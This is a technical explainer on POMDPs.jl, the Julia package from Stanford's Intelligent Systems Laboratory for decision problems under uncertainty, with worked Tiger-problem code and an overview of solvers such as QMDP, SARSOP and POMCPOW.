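# POMDPs.jl and the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's Julia software

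## What POMDPs.jl is for and why it is written in Julia

POMDPs.jl is an open-source package for sequential decision problems under uncertainty. In these problems, a person or machine must act repeatedly without being sure what each action will lead to, and often without seeing the current situation exactly. Examples include aircraft collision avoidance and spoken dialogue with a computer. The user describes the problem in Julia, a programming language for scientific computing, and passes it to other programs that compute what to do. "POMDP" stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", the mathematical model behind the package, and ".jl" is the customary ending for Julia package names. Egorov, Sunberg and colleagues presented the package in *POMDPs.jl* (2017), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

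### The model, with a houseplant

Suppose a plant's owner decides every morning whether to water it. The state is whether the soil is moist or dry. Watered soil is moist the next morning. Without water, moist soil dries out by the next morning with probability 0.3, and dry soil stays dry. The owner loses one point for the effort of each watering and five points for the damage each morning the soil is dry. If the owner has a moisture meter that is always right, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions in which the current state is visible and the next state depends, with known probabilities, on the current state and action.

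Without the meter, the state is hidden, and the owner can judge the soil only by the leaves. They droop on 80% of mornings when the soil is dry and on 10% of mornings when it is moist. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision maker sees only observations that depend on the state.

What the owner can still have is a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states, given the actions and observations so far. Say the soil was certainly moist on Tuesday and the owner did not water it. On Wednesday, before looking at the plant, the owner should put the chance of dry soil at 0.3. If the leaves droop, Bayes' rule raises it to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. If they stand upright, it falls to about 9%. For any POMDP the same step reads

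b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where b is the old belief, T the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and O the probability of observation o in the new state. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The component that does this calculation is the updater.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or belief, such as "water whenever the chance of dry soil is above 40%". A solver is a program that computes a policy, including any such threshold, from a problem definition. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point of damage ten days from now counts as about 0.6 of a point today.

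Hiding the state makes a problem much harder. A policy for a thousand visible states is a list of a thousand actions, but when the states are hidden, the policy has to cover every possible belief, and each belief is a list of a thousand probabilities. Most solvers therefore use approximations. These were good by the time of the 2017 paper, in which Egorov and colleagues point to algorithms that could handle millions of states, as well as continuous states. But they complained that people found POMDPs hard to work with.

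### The laboratory and the tools it wanted to replace

The package came out of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Its director, Mykel Kochenderfer, took a doctorate in informatics at Edinburgh in 2006 and, according to his Stanford profile, has co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety since 2018. According to a 2017 conference notice, *JuliaCon keynote II*, the laboratory works on algorithms and analytical methods for designing robust decision-making systems, and much of its research uses Julia. Kochenderfer is the last of the paper's six authors, after Maxim Egorov, Zachary Sunberg, Edward Balaban, Tim Wheeler and Jayesh Gupta.

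POMDPs.jl was designed for people who define problems, people who write solvers, and people who run experiments to compare solvers. Without a common format, every pairing of a problem with a solver may need its own translation, so five problems and ten solvers could require fifty pieces of connecting code. With a shared interface, each problem and each solver needs connecting only once, which takes fifteen pieces. POMDPs.jl itself is only that interface, a short list of types and functions with no algorithms. An online community, JuliaPOMDP, provides the solvers and tools in separate packages.

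Three existing toolkits, APPL (the Approximate POMDP Planning Toolkit), AI-Toolbox and ZMDP, could handle hidden states. All were written in C++. Egorov and colleagues grant that the C++ code ran fast, but object that it made prototyping slow and was difficult for newcomers. They also say that complicated class hierarchies and a lack of modularity made the toolkits hard to extend to new kinds of problem or new algorithms. Other frameworks of the time, including BURLAP, RLPy and rllab, were easy to extend but dealt mainly with problems whose state is visible.

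The other objection concerns how a user may describe a problem. An explicit model gives the probabilities of outcomes, like the 0.3 and the 80% for the houseplant. A generative model only produces random samples of outcomes. For the houseplant, it would be a function that takes today's soil and the owner's action and returns a randomly drawn result for tomorrow's soil and leaves. Explicit probabilities allow the exact belief calculation above, but a full table of them grows quickly. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, the transition table alone has a billion entries, and a table can't list every value of a continuous state such as an aircraft's position. A generative model can handle such a state, but a solver that works from samples has to estimate what a table would give directly.

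According to the paper, AI-Toolbox, ZMDP and the part of APPL built around the SARSOP solver accepted only explicit probability tables, while the part built around the MCVI solver accepted only generative models. POMDPs.jl accepts both, and its users define the whole problem in ordinary Julia code, without a configuration file in a separate format.

Anyone can check the objection about which kinds of model a program accepts. The other objection, that C++ slowed researchers down, is the judgement of six people who were recommending an alternative, and they give no timings or measure of programming effort to support it. Their judgement is still plausible, and it is common among scientists who program.

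### One language in place of two

It refers to the habit of writing a program twice. A researcher tries out an idea in a convenient language such as Python or MATLAB, finds that it works but runs too slowly, and then rewrites it in C or C++ or has someone else do so. The rewriting takes time and introduces errors. It also leaves two versions, so every later change to the algorithm has to be made twice, and the person who understands the mathematics may be unable to read the version in use. MIT News' *How an MIT research project became a global programming language*, from August 2026, traces Julia to this frustration, which a group of researchers began discussing in emails in 2009. Viral Shah, one of Julia's creators, says they wanted a language as easy to use as Python or MATLAB and as fast as C. They announced Julia in 2012.

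Julia is fast because it compiles functions to machine code specialised for the types of their arguments. A standard Python interpreter must look up the types of the objects each time it performs an addition. A C++ compiler determines types before the program runs, with the help of the programmer's type declarations. Julia compiles a function when the program first calls it and the argument types are known, then reuses the machine code for later calls with the same types. Programmers can therefore omit type declarations and still get fast code, though the first call is slower.

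The language's second relevant feature is multiple dispatch, Julia's rule for choosing which version of a function to run from the types of all its arguments. A function can have many versions under one name:

```julia
overlap(a::Circle, b::Circle) = distance(a, b) < a.radius + b.radius
overlap(a::Circle, b::Square) = nearest_gap(a, b) < 0
```

A call to `overlap(x, y)` runs whichever version fits the types of both shapes. Someone else can later add triangles, with their own versions of `overlap`, in a separate file without changing the original code. The equivalent mechanism in C++ selects a version by the type of a single object, which tends to lead programmers to write the large class hierarchies that Egorov and colleagues complained about.

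POMDPs.jl is only an interface. It defines a single `solve` function, to which each solver package adds its own version, and a single function for the transition probabilities, which each problem supplies in its own way. A solver can therefore run on a problem its author never saw, and Julia's compiler still specialises the combined code for that solver and problem. Julia can also call existing solvers written in C or Python, so developers could wrap old programs in the new interface rather than rewrite them all.

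### Julia in aircraft collision avoidance

The most demanding early use of Julia for this kind of work was in aviation. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. TCAS follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in tables computed in advance by optimisation. The task closely resembles the houseplant problem because the system never has an exact position for the other aircraft. Its code holds a set of weighted samples of the intruder's relative position and velocity, which is a belief in the sense defined above.

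MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the system's specification, and avionics manufacturers then write their own closed-source implementations of it. *Using julia as a Specification Language* (Moss, 2015), a set of slides for that year's conference of Julia users, describes the problems with the specification for TCAS. It gave the logic in pseudocode, an informal notation that looks like a program but that no computer can run, and used two styles, one close to English and one built on variable names. Readers saw gaps, so state charts with explanatory notes followed. Moss, who was then at Lincoln Laboratory, calls the traditional process costly and error-prone.

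A fragment of TCAS pseudocode on one of the slides has two opening brackets that are never closed. Someone may have introduced the error when copying the text onto the slide, but readers of pseudocode have no software to catch such errors. A Julia program with the same error would not start.

Moss argues that Julia suits both the manufacturer who has to read the specification and the team that has to check it. For the manufacturer, the syntax is natural and close to technical notation, and the language is free, open and well documented. Because the specification is a program, the team can run it, simulate encounters with it, examine one function at a time from the command line, and get the same results on different machines. The team also generated the document from the tested Julia files, so the printed algorithm was the same one that had run in the simulations. A tool typeset the code with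 the English descriptions, linked every function name to its definition and drew data-flow diagrams by analysing the code.

An executable specification can also be used to generate tests. The team at Johns Hopkins had to produce a test suite that exercised every branch of the specification, so that a manufacturer's version could be compared with it. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation*, a 2019 HCSS conference abstract, describes their tool, FastPACE. It starts from a chosen branch in the code, works backwards to the conditions that inputs must meet to reach it, and uses a logic solver to look for such inputs. The method ran into the limits of existing logic solvers, but the alternative was extensive manual work, and the team found a specification in Julia easier to analyse than the usual mixture of prose and pseudocode. The standards body RTCA published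 the specification as DO-385.

The code also had to be fast enough to simulate encounters in bulk. Moss reports that one million simulated encounters on 512 processor cores took 23 minutes in C++, 34 minutes in precompiled Julia and 36 minutes from Julia source, so Julia took roughly 50% longer than C++. This is a single benchmark from an advocate of Julia, using a 2015 version of the language, but C++ is the right language to compare Julia with.

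The compilation delay is clearer in later slides from Lincoln Laboratory. In *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development*, Gjersvik (2019) found that precompiled Julia was nearly twice as fast as Julia source over 1,500 playback simulations. The gap is wider than in Moss's run, probably because each of Moss's cores started up once and then worked through about 2,000 encounters, while Gjersvik's shorter job had less work over which to spread the startup time. Launching many brief Julia programs is likely to cause similar delays.

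MIT News gives a much more flattering figure, reporting that researchers wrote a program for avoiding aircraft collisions in Julia and found it "about 50 times faster" than an earlier version in Python. The article does not identify the program, the researchers or the measurement. Neither Moss nor Gjersvik gives a comparison with Python. Gjersvik reports speed-ups of 30 to 90 times, but those came from spreading simulations over a computing cluster, not from the choice of language. A factor of 50 over plain Python is believable for numerical code, but the claim has no traceable source, and the comparison with C++ is a better guide to what Julia can do.

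Moss and Gjersvik describe Julia code that the ACAS X team wrote for its own purposes, and neither mentions POMDPs.jl. Their experience supports the claim that Julia is readable enough to serve as a specification and fast enough for large simulations, but it is not evidence about the package itself.

In their 2017 paper, Egorov and colleagues give flexible prototyping and high performance as the reasons for using Julia. Neither they nor Moss say that ACAS X brought the Stanford laboratory to the language, though some of the same people were involved in both. Moss names the laboratory among the ACAS X programme's collaborators, thanks Kochenderfer for help with the slides, and lists him as a contact for a Julia tool that searches for the most likely failures of ACAS X.

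### Julia in the laboratory's textbooks

The idea of printing code that runs also shaped three textbooks by Kochenderfer and various co-authors. *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), by Kochenderfer and Wheeler, and *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, give their algorithms in Julia where most textbooks would use pseudocode. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz, Moss and colleagues, covers methods for finding how a safety-critical system can fail. Its publication date has moved. Moss's abstract for the JuliaCon talk *Julia in Academia* (2025) gives the year as 2025, the authors' web page still marked the book as a preview in May 2026, and a bookseller's entry for the MIT Press edition (2026) listed it for about 10 November 2026. Whether it appeared on that date is unconfirmed.

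Moss explains the choice in the abstract. The algorithms are short and readers can run them. The authors produce the figures and worked examples by running the same code that appears on the page, so a mistake in an algorithm has a fair chance of showing up as a wrong figure. Multiple dispatch keeps the code compact, as does Julia's support for mathematical symbols. A variable can be called α and a comparison can use ≤, so a line of code can look much like the equation it implements. *Julia* (2022), the appendix on the language in the decision-making book, adds that Julia is high-level enough to read easily and is also fast.

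The code in the books does not use all of that speed. It omits type declarations on data structures to save space, which reduces performance, according to the appendix. Kochenderfer and colleagues invite corrections on the book's code repository and especially ask for changes that favor "clarity over speed".

The textbook code is separate from POMDPs.jl and can't substitute for it. The book's appendix introduces Graphs.jl, Distributions.jl and JuMP.jl as its key packages, for networks, probability distributions and optimisation problems respectively. POMDPs.jl is not among them, and the book defines its own small types for what it needs. Someone who learns the subject from the book will recognise the ideas in POMDPs.jl but not the definitions, and will have to restate a problem through the package's interface before any JuliaPOMDP solver can work on it.

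## Defining a problem and simulating it

POMDPs.jl contains only the interface, so every project needs other packages. POMDPTools supplies the components that most projects share, including probability distributions, belief updaters and simulators. JuliaPOMDP's *POMDPTools* compares the package to the standard library of a programming language. Each solver is a separate package, so `Pkg.add("QMDP")` installs one simple solver without the others. JuliaPOMDP's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that this separation saves users from installing solvers they will never run and lets people outside the organisation write a solver without working in anyone else's source code.

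### Problem, solver and experiment

Egorov and colleagues divide the work into a problem, a solver and an experiment. For each part, the interface has abstract types, which are categories that hold no data, and functions that contain little or no code. Users create their own types within these categories and write their own versions of the functions.

| Part | Abstract types | Main functions to write |
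|---|---|---|
| Problem | `POMDP` or `MDP` | `states`, `actions`, `observations`, `transition`, `observation`, `reward`, `discount`, `initialstate` |
| Solver | `Solver`, `Policy`, `Updater` | `solve`, `action`, `initialize_belief`, `update` |
| Experiment | `Simulator` | `simulate` |

Someone who only wants to solve a problem writes the functions in the top row, often only some of them. For example, an MDP needs no observation functions.

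A `Solver` holds settings. The function `solve` takes a solver and a problem and returns a `Policy`, and `action` then returns the policy's choice of action for a given belief. An offline solver does nearly all its computation in `solve`, before the policy is used. An online solver does most of its computation in `action`, at each decision, so `solve` can return quickly even if the solver is slow. According to JuliaPOMDP's *Concepts and Architecture*, `solve` may do nothing except store the problem inside the policy for an online solver.

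The interface also defines a belief more loosely than the mathematics does. It can be any information the policy uses to choose an action, such as a list of past observations or the internal state of a neural network. For most problems, it is still a probability distribution.

In 2017 the interface had 10 abstract types and 37 functions. JuliaPOMDP's *API Documentation* lists the six types in the table, 34 functions and one macro, `@gen`. Many of the names are different, which causes trouble for anyone who starts from old code.

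### The Tiger problem

The usual first example is the Tiger problem, which Egorov and colleagues take from a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. A player faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. On each turn the player can open a door or listen. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time, and the player loses 1 point for it. The player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other one. After a door opens, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues. The discount factor is 0.95.

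In the package's README, Egorov and colleagues write the problem with QuickPOMDPs, an add-on for short definitions. A more compact version of the same model is:

```julia
using POMDPs, POMDPTools, QuickPOMDPs

doors = [:left, :right]
other(d) = d == :left ? :right : :left

tiger = QuickPOMDP(
    states       = doors,                      # where the tiger is
    actions      = [:left, :right, :listen],   # open a door, or listen
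    observations = doors,                      # where the growl seems to be
    initialstate = Uniform(doors),
    discount     = 0.95,
    transition   = (s, a) -> a == :listen ? Deterministic(s) : Uniform(doors),
    observation  = (a, sp) -> a == :listen ?
        SparseCat([sp, other(sp)], [0.85, 0.15]) : Uniform(doors),
    reward       = (s, a) -> a == :listen ? -1.0 : (a == s ? -100.0 : 10.0)
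)
```

The form `x ? y : z` means "if x then y, otherwise z", and `sp` stands for s′, the state after the action. The functions `transition` and `observation` return distributions, not single outcomes. `Deterministic` puts all the probability on one value, `Uniform` spreads it evenly, and `SparseCat` pairs a list of values with a list of probabilities.

Nearly every feature of the full interface is available this way, and JuliaPOMDP's *QuickPOMDPs.jl* recommends it to people coming from MATLAB, because it needs no object-oriented programming. The longer form, in which the user defines a type, is better for a model with adjustable numbers:

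```julia
struct Tiger <: POMDP{Symbol, Symbol, Symbol}
    accuracy::Float64
end

POMDPs.observation(m::Tiger, a, sp) = a == :listen ?
    SparseCat([sp, other(sp)], [m.accuracy, 1 - m.accuracy]) : Uniform(doors)
```

The three `Symbol`s are the types of the states, actions and observations. With the other functions written in the same way, `Tiger(0.85)` and `Tiger(0.7)` are two problems, and the agent hears more accurately in the first. Unlike in the QuickPOMDPs version, every function takes the model `m` as its first argument. The annotation `m::Tiger` is essential because multiple dispatch uses it to select this version of `observation` when a solver calls the function.

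### From growls to beliefs

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the general belief formula gets simpler. If b is the current probability that the tiger is on the left, then after a growl from the left

b′ = 0.85 b / (0.85 b + 0.15 (1 − b))

The belief starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.85 after one growl from the left. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.50.

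If the tiger is on the left with probability b, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100.

| Growls so far | Chance the tiger is on the left | Expected immediate reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Opening a door breaks even when the probability of choosing correctly is 10/11, or about 0.91. A player who opens a door after a single growl will be right 85% of the time and still lose points on average. The table alone doesn't determine when to stop listening, because listening again loses a point and delays the prize, and opening a door starts a new round. The solver computes the best rule by taking these future rewards into account as well.

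The belief calculation needs no solver:

```julia
up = DiscreteUpdater(tiger)
b0 = initialize_belief(up, initialstate(tiger))
b1 = update(up, b0, :listen, :left)
b2 = update(up, b1, :listen, :left)
pdf(b2, :left)      # about 0.97
```

`DiscreteUpdater` applies Bayes' rule exactly, for problems whose states can be listed. Checking a couple of beliefs by hand like this is a quick way to test a new problem definition, because a mistake in `transition` or `observation` often produces a wrong probability.

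### When to write `transition` and when to write `gen`

Tiger has an explicit model, with every probability in the code. Suppose instead that the problem is a drone, and that the user has a flight simulator, `drone_step`, which returns a random next position but no probabilities. The user can still write `transition` by wrapping the simulator in an `ImplicitDistribution`, a distribution that can produce samples and nothing else:

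```julia
transition = (s, a) -> ImplicitDistribution(rng -> drone_step(s, a, rng))
```

The other function, `gen`, is for a simulator that produces two or more of the next state, observation and reward together and can't easily separate them. JuliaPOMDP's example is a robot whose reward builds up while it moves, so the start and end points alone don't determine it. For a POMDP, `gen` returns all three under the names `sp`, `o` and `r`. It may leave out the observation if the user has defined the `observation` function separately.

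Users who define a problem never write or change `@gen`. Solvers and simulators call it when they need a sample, and it produces one from whichever functions the problem defines. For Tiger, `@gen(:sp, :o, :r)(tiger, s, a)` draws the next state from `transition`, draws an observation from `observation` and computes the reward with `reward`. For a problem that defines `gen`, `@gen` calls `gen`. A solver that called `gen` directly would fail on Tiger, which doesn't define it.

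Many online solvers need only samples, but a purely generative definition rules out solvers that need probabilities, such as QMDP. It also makes beliefs harder to compute. A particle filter represents a belief by a set of sampled states, and after each observation it gives more weight to the states that make that observation likely. It therefore needs the likelihood of the observation, even when the rest of the model only gives samples. JuliaPOMDP's *Model Tools* describes a shortcut called `obs_weight`, which returns a number proportional to that likelihood. If a sensor's error characteristics are known, it is better to define them explicitly, even if the drone's motion has to come from a simulator.

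The argument `rng` in the drone code is a random number generator. A simulator written in another language may have to ignore it. The usual effect is that runs can't be repeated exactly, but DESPOT, an online algorithm, relies on controlling the random numbers and may lose some of its guarantees.

### One pass through the simulation loop

JuliaPOMDP's *Simulation Standard* fixes the order of events, so that results from different simulators are comparable. The simulator keeps the true state `s` and a belief `b`, and each pass has five steps:

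1. Stop if `isterminal` is true for `s`.
2. Get an action from the policy, using `b` and not `s`.
3. Use `@gen` to sample the next state, the observation and the reward.
4. Multiply the reward by the current discount and add it to the total. Then multiply the discount, which starts at 1, by the discount factor.
5. Use the updater to compute the new belief from the action and the observation.

Suppose the tiger is on the left and the policy listens until the belief passes 0.95. On the first pass, the policy receives a belief of 0.50 and listens. The growl comes from the left, the total falls to −1, and the belief rises to 0.85. On the second pass, the policy hears the growl from the left again, the total falls by another 0.95, and the belief passes the threshold. On the third, the policy opens the right-hand door, which adds 10 × 0.9025 and brings the total to about 7.08.

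The loop in the 2017 paper discounts even the first reward, so it would give the same game a slightly different total, about 6.72. This doesn't change which of two policies is better, but totals from the old loop can't be compared directly with totals from the new one.

Tiger has no terminal state, so a simulation needs a limit on the number of steps:

```julia
using QMDP
policy = solve(QMDPSolver(), tiger)
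simulate(RolloutSimulator(max_steps=100), tiger, policy)

for (b, a, o) in stepthrough(tiger, policy, "b,a,o", max_steps=5)
    println(pdf(b, :left), "  ", a, "  ", o)
end
```

`RolloutSimulator` returns only the discounted total reward. A `stepthrough` loop shows each decision, which is more useful when the problem definition is new. `HistoryRecorder` saves a complete run for later inspection. The total from a single run depends heavily on chance, so comparing policies takes many runs.

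POMDPs.jl has terminal states but no terminal actions. For Tiger to end when a door opens, opening a door would have to lead to a third state, say `:over`, for which `isterminal` returns true.

### Mistakes in a definition

Mistakes that stop the program are the easiest to find. If a solver needs a function that the problem lacks, Julia raises a `MethodError` that names the function. The same error appears when the function exists but takes a different number of arguments. This is common with `reward`, which can depend on the state and action alone or also on the next state and the observation. Some solvers, including SARSOP, use only the version that takes the state and action, which must then return the average reward over the possible outcomes. The `StateActionReward` wrapper in POMDPTools computes this average.

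The POMDPLinter tool can list what some solvers require, but developers maintain those lists separately from the solvers' code. JuliaPOMDP's *Defining POMDPs and MDPs* often advises running the solver on a simple prototype and fixing each `MethodError` in turn. If a required function seems impossible to write, such as one that lists all the states of a drone, the solver is probably wrong for the problem.

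Code from the 2017 paper fails even earlier, with a syntax error, because current Julia no longer has the keywords `immutable` and `type`. Replacing them exposes other changes since 2017. An old page of JuliaPOMDP's documentation, *Explicit POMDP Interface*, fully defines the Tiger problem, but much of the vocabulary is out of date.

| Old code | Current code |
|---|---|
| `immutable`, `type` | `struct`, `mutable struct` |
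| `importall POMDPs` | `using POMDPs`, with `POMDPs.` before each function the user defines |
| `POMDPs.add("QMDP")` | `Pkg.add("QMDP")` |
| `POMDPToolbox` | `POMDPTools` |
| `n_states(m)` | `length(states(m))` |
| `action_index` | `actionindex` |
| `iterator(d)` | `support(d)` |
| `initial_state_distribution` | `initialstate` |
| `generate_s`, `generate_sor` and similar | `transition` or `gen` to define, `@gen` to call |

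The literal replacement of `type` by `mutable struct` is a bad choice for states. By default, Julia treats two mutable objects as different even if their contents are the same:

```julia
mutable struct Cell
    x::Int
end
Cell(3) == Cell(3)      # false; true with a plain struct
```

Programs often store results in a dictionary with the state as the key. Looking up a fresh copy of a mutable state then raises a `KeyError`, even though the dictionary has an identical-looking entry. A search algorithm that counts visits to each state may instead make a new entry every time without raising an error. A plain `struct` that contains an array has the same problem. Numbers, symbols, tuples of these and plain structs built from them are safe.

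The order of the states can also cause silent errors. Solvers for finite problems number the states with `stateindex`, but the interface doesn't require `states` to list them in that order. Code that assumes the third number in a belief belongs to the third state in the list can therefore attach probabilities to the wrong states. POMDPTools provides `ordered_states`, which returns the states in index order, and matching functions for actions and observations. Calling `pdf(b, :left)` returns the probability of the state `:left` regardless of the order.

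JuliaPOMDP's *Defining a POMDP* illustrates how errors go unnoticed. It defines one problem in four ways. A baby is sated or hungry, a sated baby who isn't fed becomes hungry with probability 0.1, and a hungry baby stays hungry until fed. Only the QuickPOMDPs version matches this description. The version with its own state type compares the state with the symbol `:sated`, but the two are never equal, so a sated baby always becomes hungry unless fed. In the `gen` version, a hungry baby who isn't fed becomes sated 90% of the time. The version built from tables gives a reward of 0 for ignoring a hungry baby, instead of the −10 specified in the text.

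All of this code can run without an error message. POMDPTools has a check, `has_consistent_distributions`, that catches probabilities that don't add up to 1, and it is worth running on every finite problem. It would not catch the faulty comparison, because "hungry with certainty" is a valid distribution. Asking the model directly would:

```julia
m = explicit_crying_baby_pomdp
pdf(transition(m, CryingBabyState(false), :ignore), CryingBabyState(true))
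# 1.0, but should be 0.1
```

The best protection is to ask a few such questions and work out the answers from the written description rather than the code. A reader who copies one of these examples as a template should start from the QuickPOMDPs version.

### Using the package from Python

Python users can define and solve problems with the quickpomdps package. The code is close to the Julia version and uses the same keywords, with `transition`, `observation` and `reward` written as Python functions. The example in JuliaPOMDP's *quickpomdps* has an agent on a line of numbered positions that must stop at 0. Its position readings are accurate near a light at position 10 and get worse farther away, so the agent may do better by walking to the light first. Stopping moves the agent to an extra position beyond the end of the line, which the code treats as terminal.

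Installation requires `pip install quickpomdps` and a working copy of Julia. The first import also installs the necessary Julia packages, by default in the user's global Julia environment, where they can affect other projects. Setting the variable `JULIA_PROJECT` before the first import makes them install in a different environment.

The bridge depends on an older package, PyJulia. JuliaPy's *PyJulia* states that development has moved to a successor, PythonCall.jl and juliacall. Ecosyste.ms' *quickpomdps*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, gave August 2023 as the date of the bridge's last change when the index last checked in April 2025. The bridge can also be slow, because a solver may call the user's functions millions of times, and each call to a Python function loses the speed of compiled Julia code. It is fine for trying out a small problem, but for anything larger, a Python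 user is probably better off writing the definition in Julia and calling it through juliacall.

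## Choosing a solver and checking its answer

After defining a problem correctly, the user still has to choose a solver. A July 2024 copy of the POMDPs.jl README lists 15 packages just for problems with hidden states. The user can rule out most of them by asking whether the decision maker can see the state, whether a program could list every state, action and observation or some are continuous, and whether there is time to compute before acting or only while acting. A battery-powered sensor, for example, can look up a stored policy but may not have the power to run a search at every decision.

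| Problem | When to compute | Packages to try |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state, everything listable | Before acting | DiscreteValueIteration |
| Visible state, very many or continuous states | While acting | MCTS |
| Hidden state, everything listable | Before acting | QMDP for a quick answer, then SARSOP or NativeSARSOP |
| Hidden state, too many states to list, few possible observations | While acting | BasicPOMCP, ARDESPOT |
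| Hidden state, continuous observations | While acting | POMCPOW, AdaOPS, ParticleFilterTrees |
| Hidden state, too large for SARSOP | Before acting | POMCGraphSearch, MCVI |

DiscreteValueIteration starts with a guess at the value of each state. For each state, it finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted average value of the states that could follow, and replaces the guess with that sum. It repeats this until the values stop changing. MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) simulates sequences of actions from the current state. The solvers for hidden states build on these two methods.

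### QMDP on the Tiger problem

QMDP borrows its answer from the easier problem in which the state is visible:

1. Solve the problem as if the state were visible. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards.
2. At each decision, average Q(s, a) over the states, weighting each by its probability in the belief.
3. Take the action with the highest average.

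The averages would be exactly right if the state became visible one step later.

In the Tiger problem, a player who could see the tiger would open the safe door every turn and collect 10 points, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. Under QMDP, listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189. Opening a door that is safe with probability p is worth 110p − 100 now and 190 in the future, or 90 + 110p in total. This exceeds 189 only if p is above 0.9. One growl gives a probability of 0.85 and two matching growls give 0.97, so QMDP listens until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two.

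To find what this rule really earns, let V₀ be its value at an even belief and V₁ its value after one growl. The next growl agrees with the first with probability 0.745. The player then opens a door for an average of 6.68 points and starts again. Otherwise the belief returns to even. So

V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (4.975 + 0.96275 V₀)

which gives V₀ = 19.37. Opening after a single growl would be worth −73.6, and holding out for a lead of three would be worth 16.3. QMDP has found a good rule, but its own estimate of the rule's value, 189, is almost ten times too high.

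QMDP assumes the tiger will be visible after one turn, so it gives the growl no value and listens only because that loses the least reward in the meantime. Suppose the game also has a "wait" action that has zero reward and reveals nothing. Waiting scores 0.95 × 200 = 190, which beats listening at every belief. At an even belief, opening a door scores only 145, so QMDP waits. The belief doesn't change, so it keeps waiting forever and earns 0, although the listening rule is still available and still worth 19.37. Adding the action raises QMDP's estimate from 189 to 190 but reduces its actual return to 0, so you can't judge a solver's policy by its own estimate.

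QMDP is still a sensible first solver because it is fast and often good enough when information arrives regardless of what the decision maker does. It is a poor choice when the decision maker has to pay for information or take extra steps to get it.

### SARSOP

SARSOP also computes its policy in advance, but it takes the value of information into account. A fixed plan for Tiger, such as "listen, then open the door away from the growl", has one expected total if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. At any belief, the plan's value is a weighted average of these two numbers, so a graph of it against the belief is a straight line. With many plans, the best value at each belief is the height of the highest line. SARSOP builds up a collection of such lines, called alpha vectors:

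1. Start with a few simple plans, whose lines give a lower bound on the best possible value, and an optimistic upper bound.
2. From the starting belief, follow the actions and observations that look most promising under the two bounds, and collect the beliefs they lead to.
3. At each collected belief, find the best action to put in front of the plans already known, and add the line for the resulting plan.
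4. Drop lines that other lines make unnecessary and beliefs that only poor actions reach. Repeat until the bounds at the starting belief are close together or time runs out.

The saving comes from step 2, because a good Tiger player who starts at 0.50 meets only a handful of beliefs, and SARSOP needn't work out what to do at the others. SARSOP's lower bound is also more trustworthy than QMDP's estimate, because the policy achieves that value in the model. Eddy, Yel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* that QMDP's estimate is only an upper bound.

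SARSOP needs explicit probabilities and can handle only a limited number of them. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested it on RockSample, in which a robot with a noisy sensor collects good rocks on a grid. SARSOP solved a version with 247,808 states, but the model for a version with 7.4 million states was too large to generate and store.

Two packages provide the SARSOP algorithm. JuliaPOMDP's *SARSOP* wraps the APPL program and writes its input file automatically. NativeSARSOP has only Julia dependencies.

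### POMCP and POMCPOW

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) avoids the size limit by planning only for the current belief. It needs no probabilities, only a generative model. Before each decision it builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and observations:

1. Draw a state from the current belief.
2. Walk down the tree. At each point choose the action with the highest score Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the action's average total so far, N the number of visits to this point and n the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions with few trials, and the constant c sets how strongly.
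3. Use the generative model to draw the next state, observation and reward, and follow the branch for that observation.
4. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and estimate the remaining reward, usually by playing on with a simple or random policy.
5. Update the averages along the path.

After perhaps a thousand such passes, POMCP takes the action with the best average at the top of the tree. It then uses the real observation to update the belief and searches again.

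This works for growls because there are only two kinds. But a continuous sensor reading almost never occurs twice, so every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never gets deeper than one layer. A technique called progressive widening limits the number of branches and reuses old observations once the limit is reached. However, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, show that each branch still contains only the one state that produced its observation, so the search proceeds as if one reading had revealed the state. They prove that a slightly modified version of the algorithm converges to the QMDP values, so running it longer doesn't correct the error.

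Their remedy, POMCPOW, lets many simulated states share a branch. When a simulation reaches an observation, the algorithm adds the simulated state to that branch, weighted by the likelihood of the observation in that state. It then draws a state from the weighted collection and continues from there. A state that would rarely produce the observation stays in the belief with a small weight, so the branch keeps some uncertainty and gathering information can be worthwhile. But like a particle filter, POMCPOW needs the likelihood of observations.

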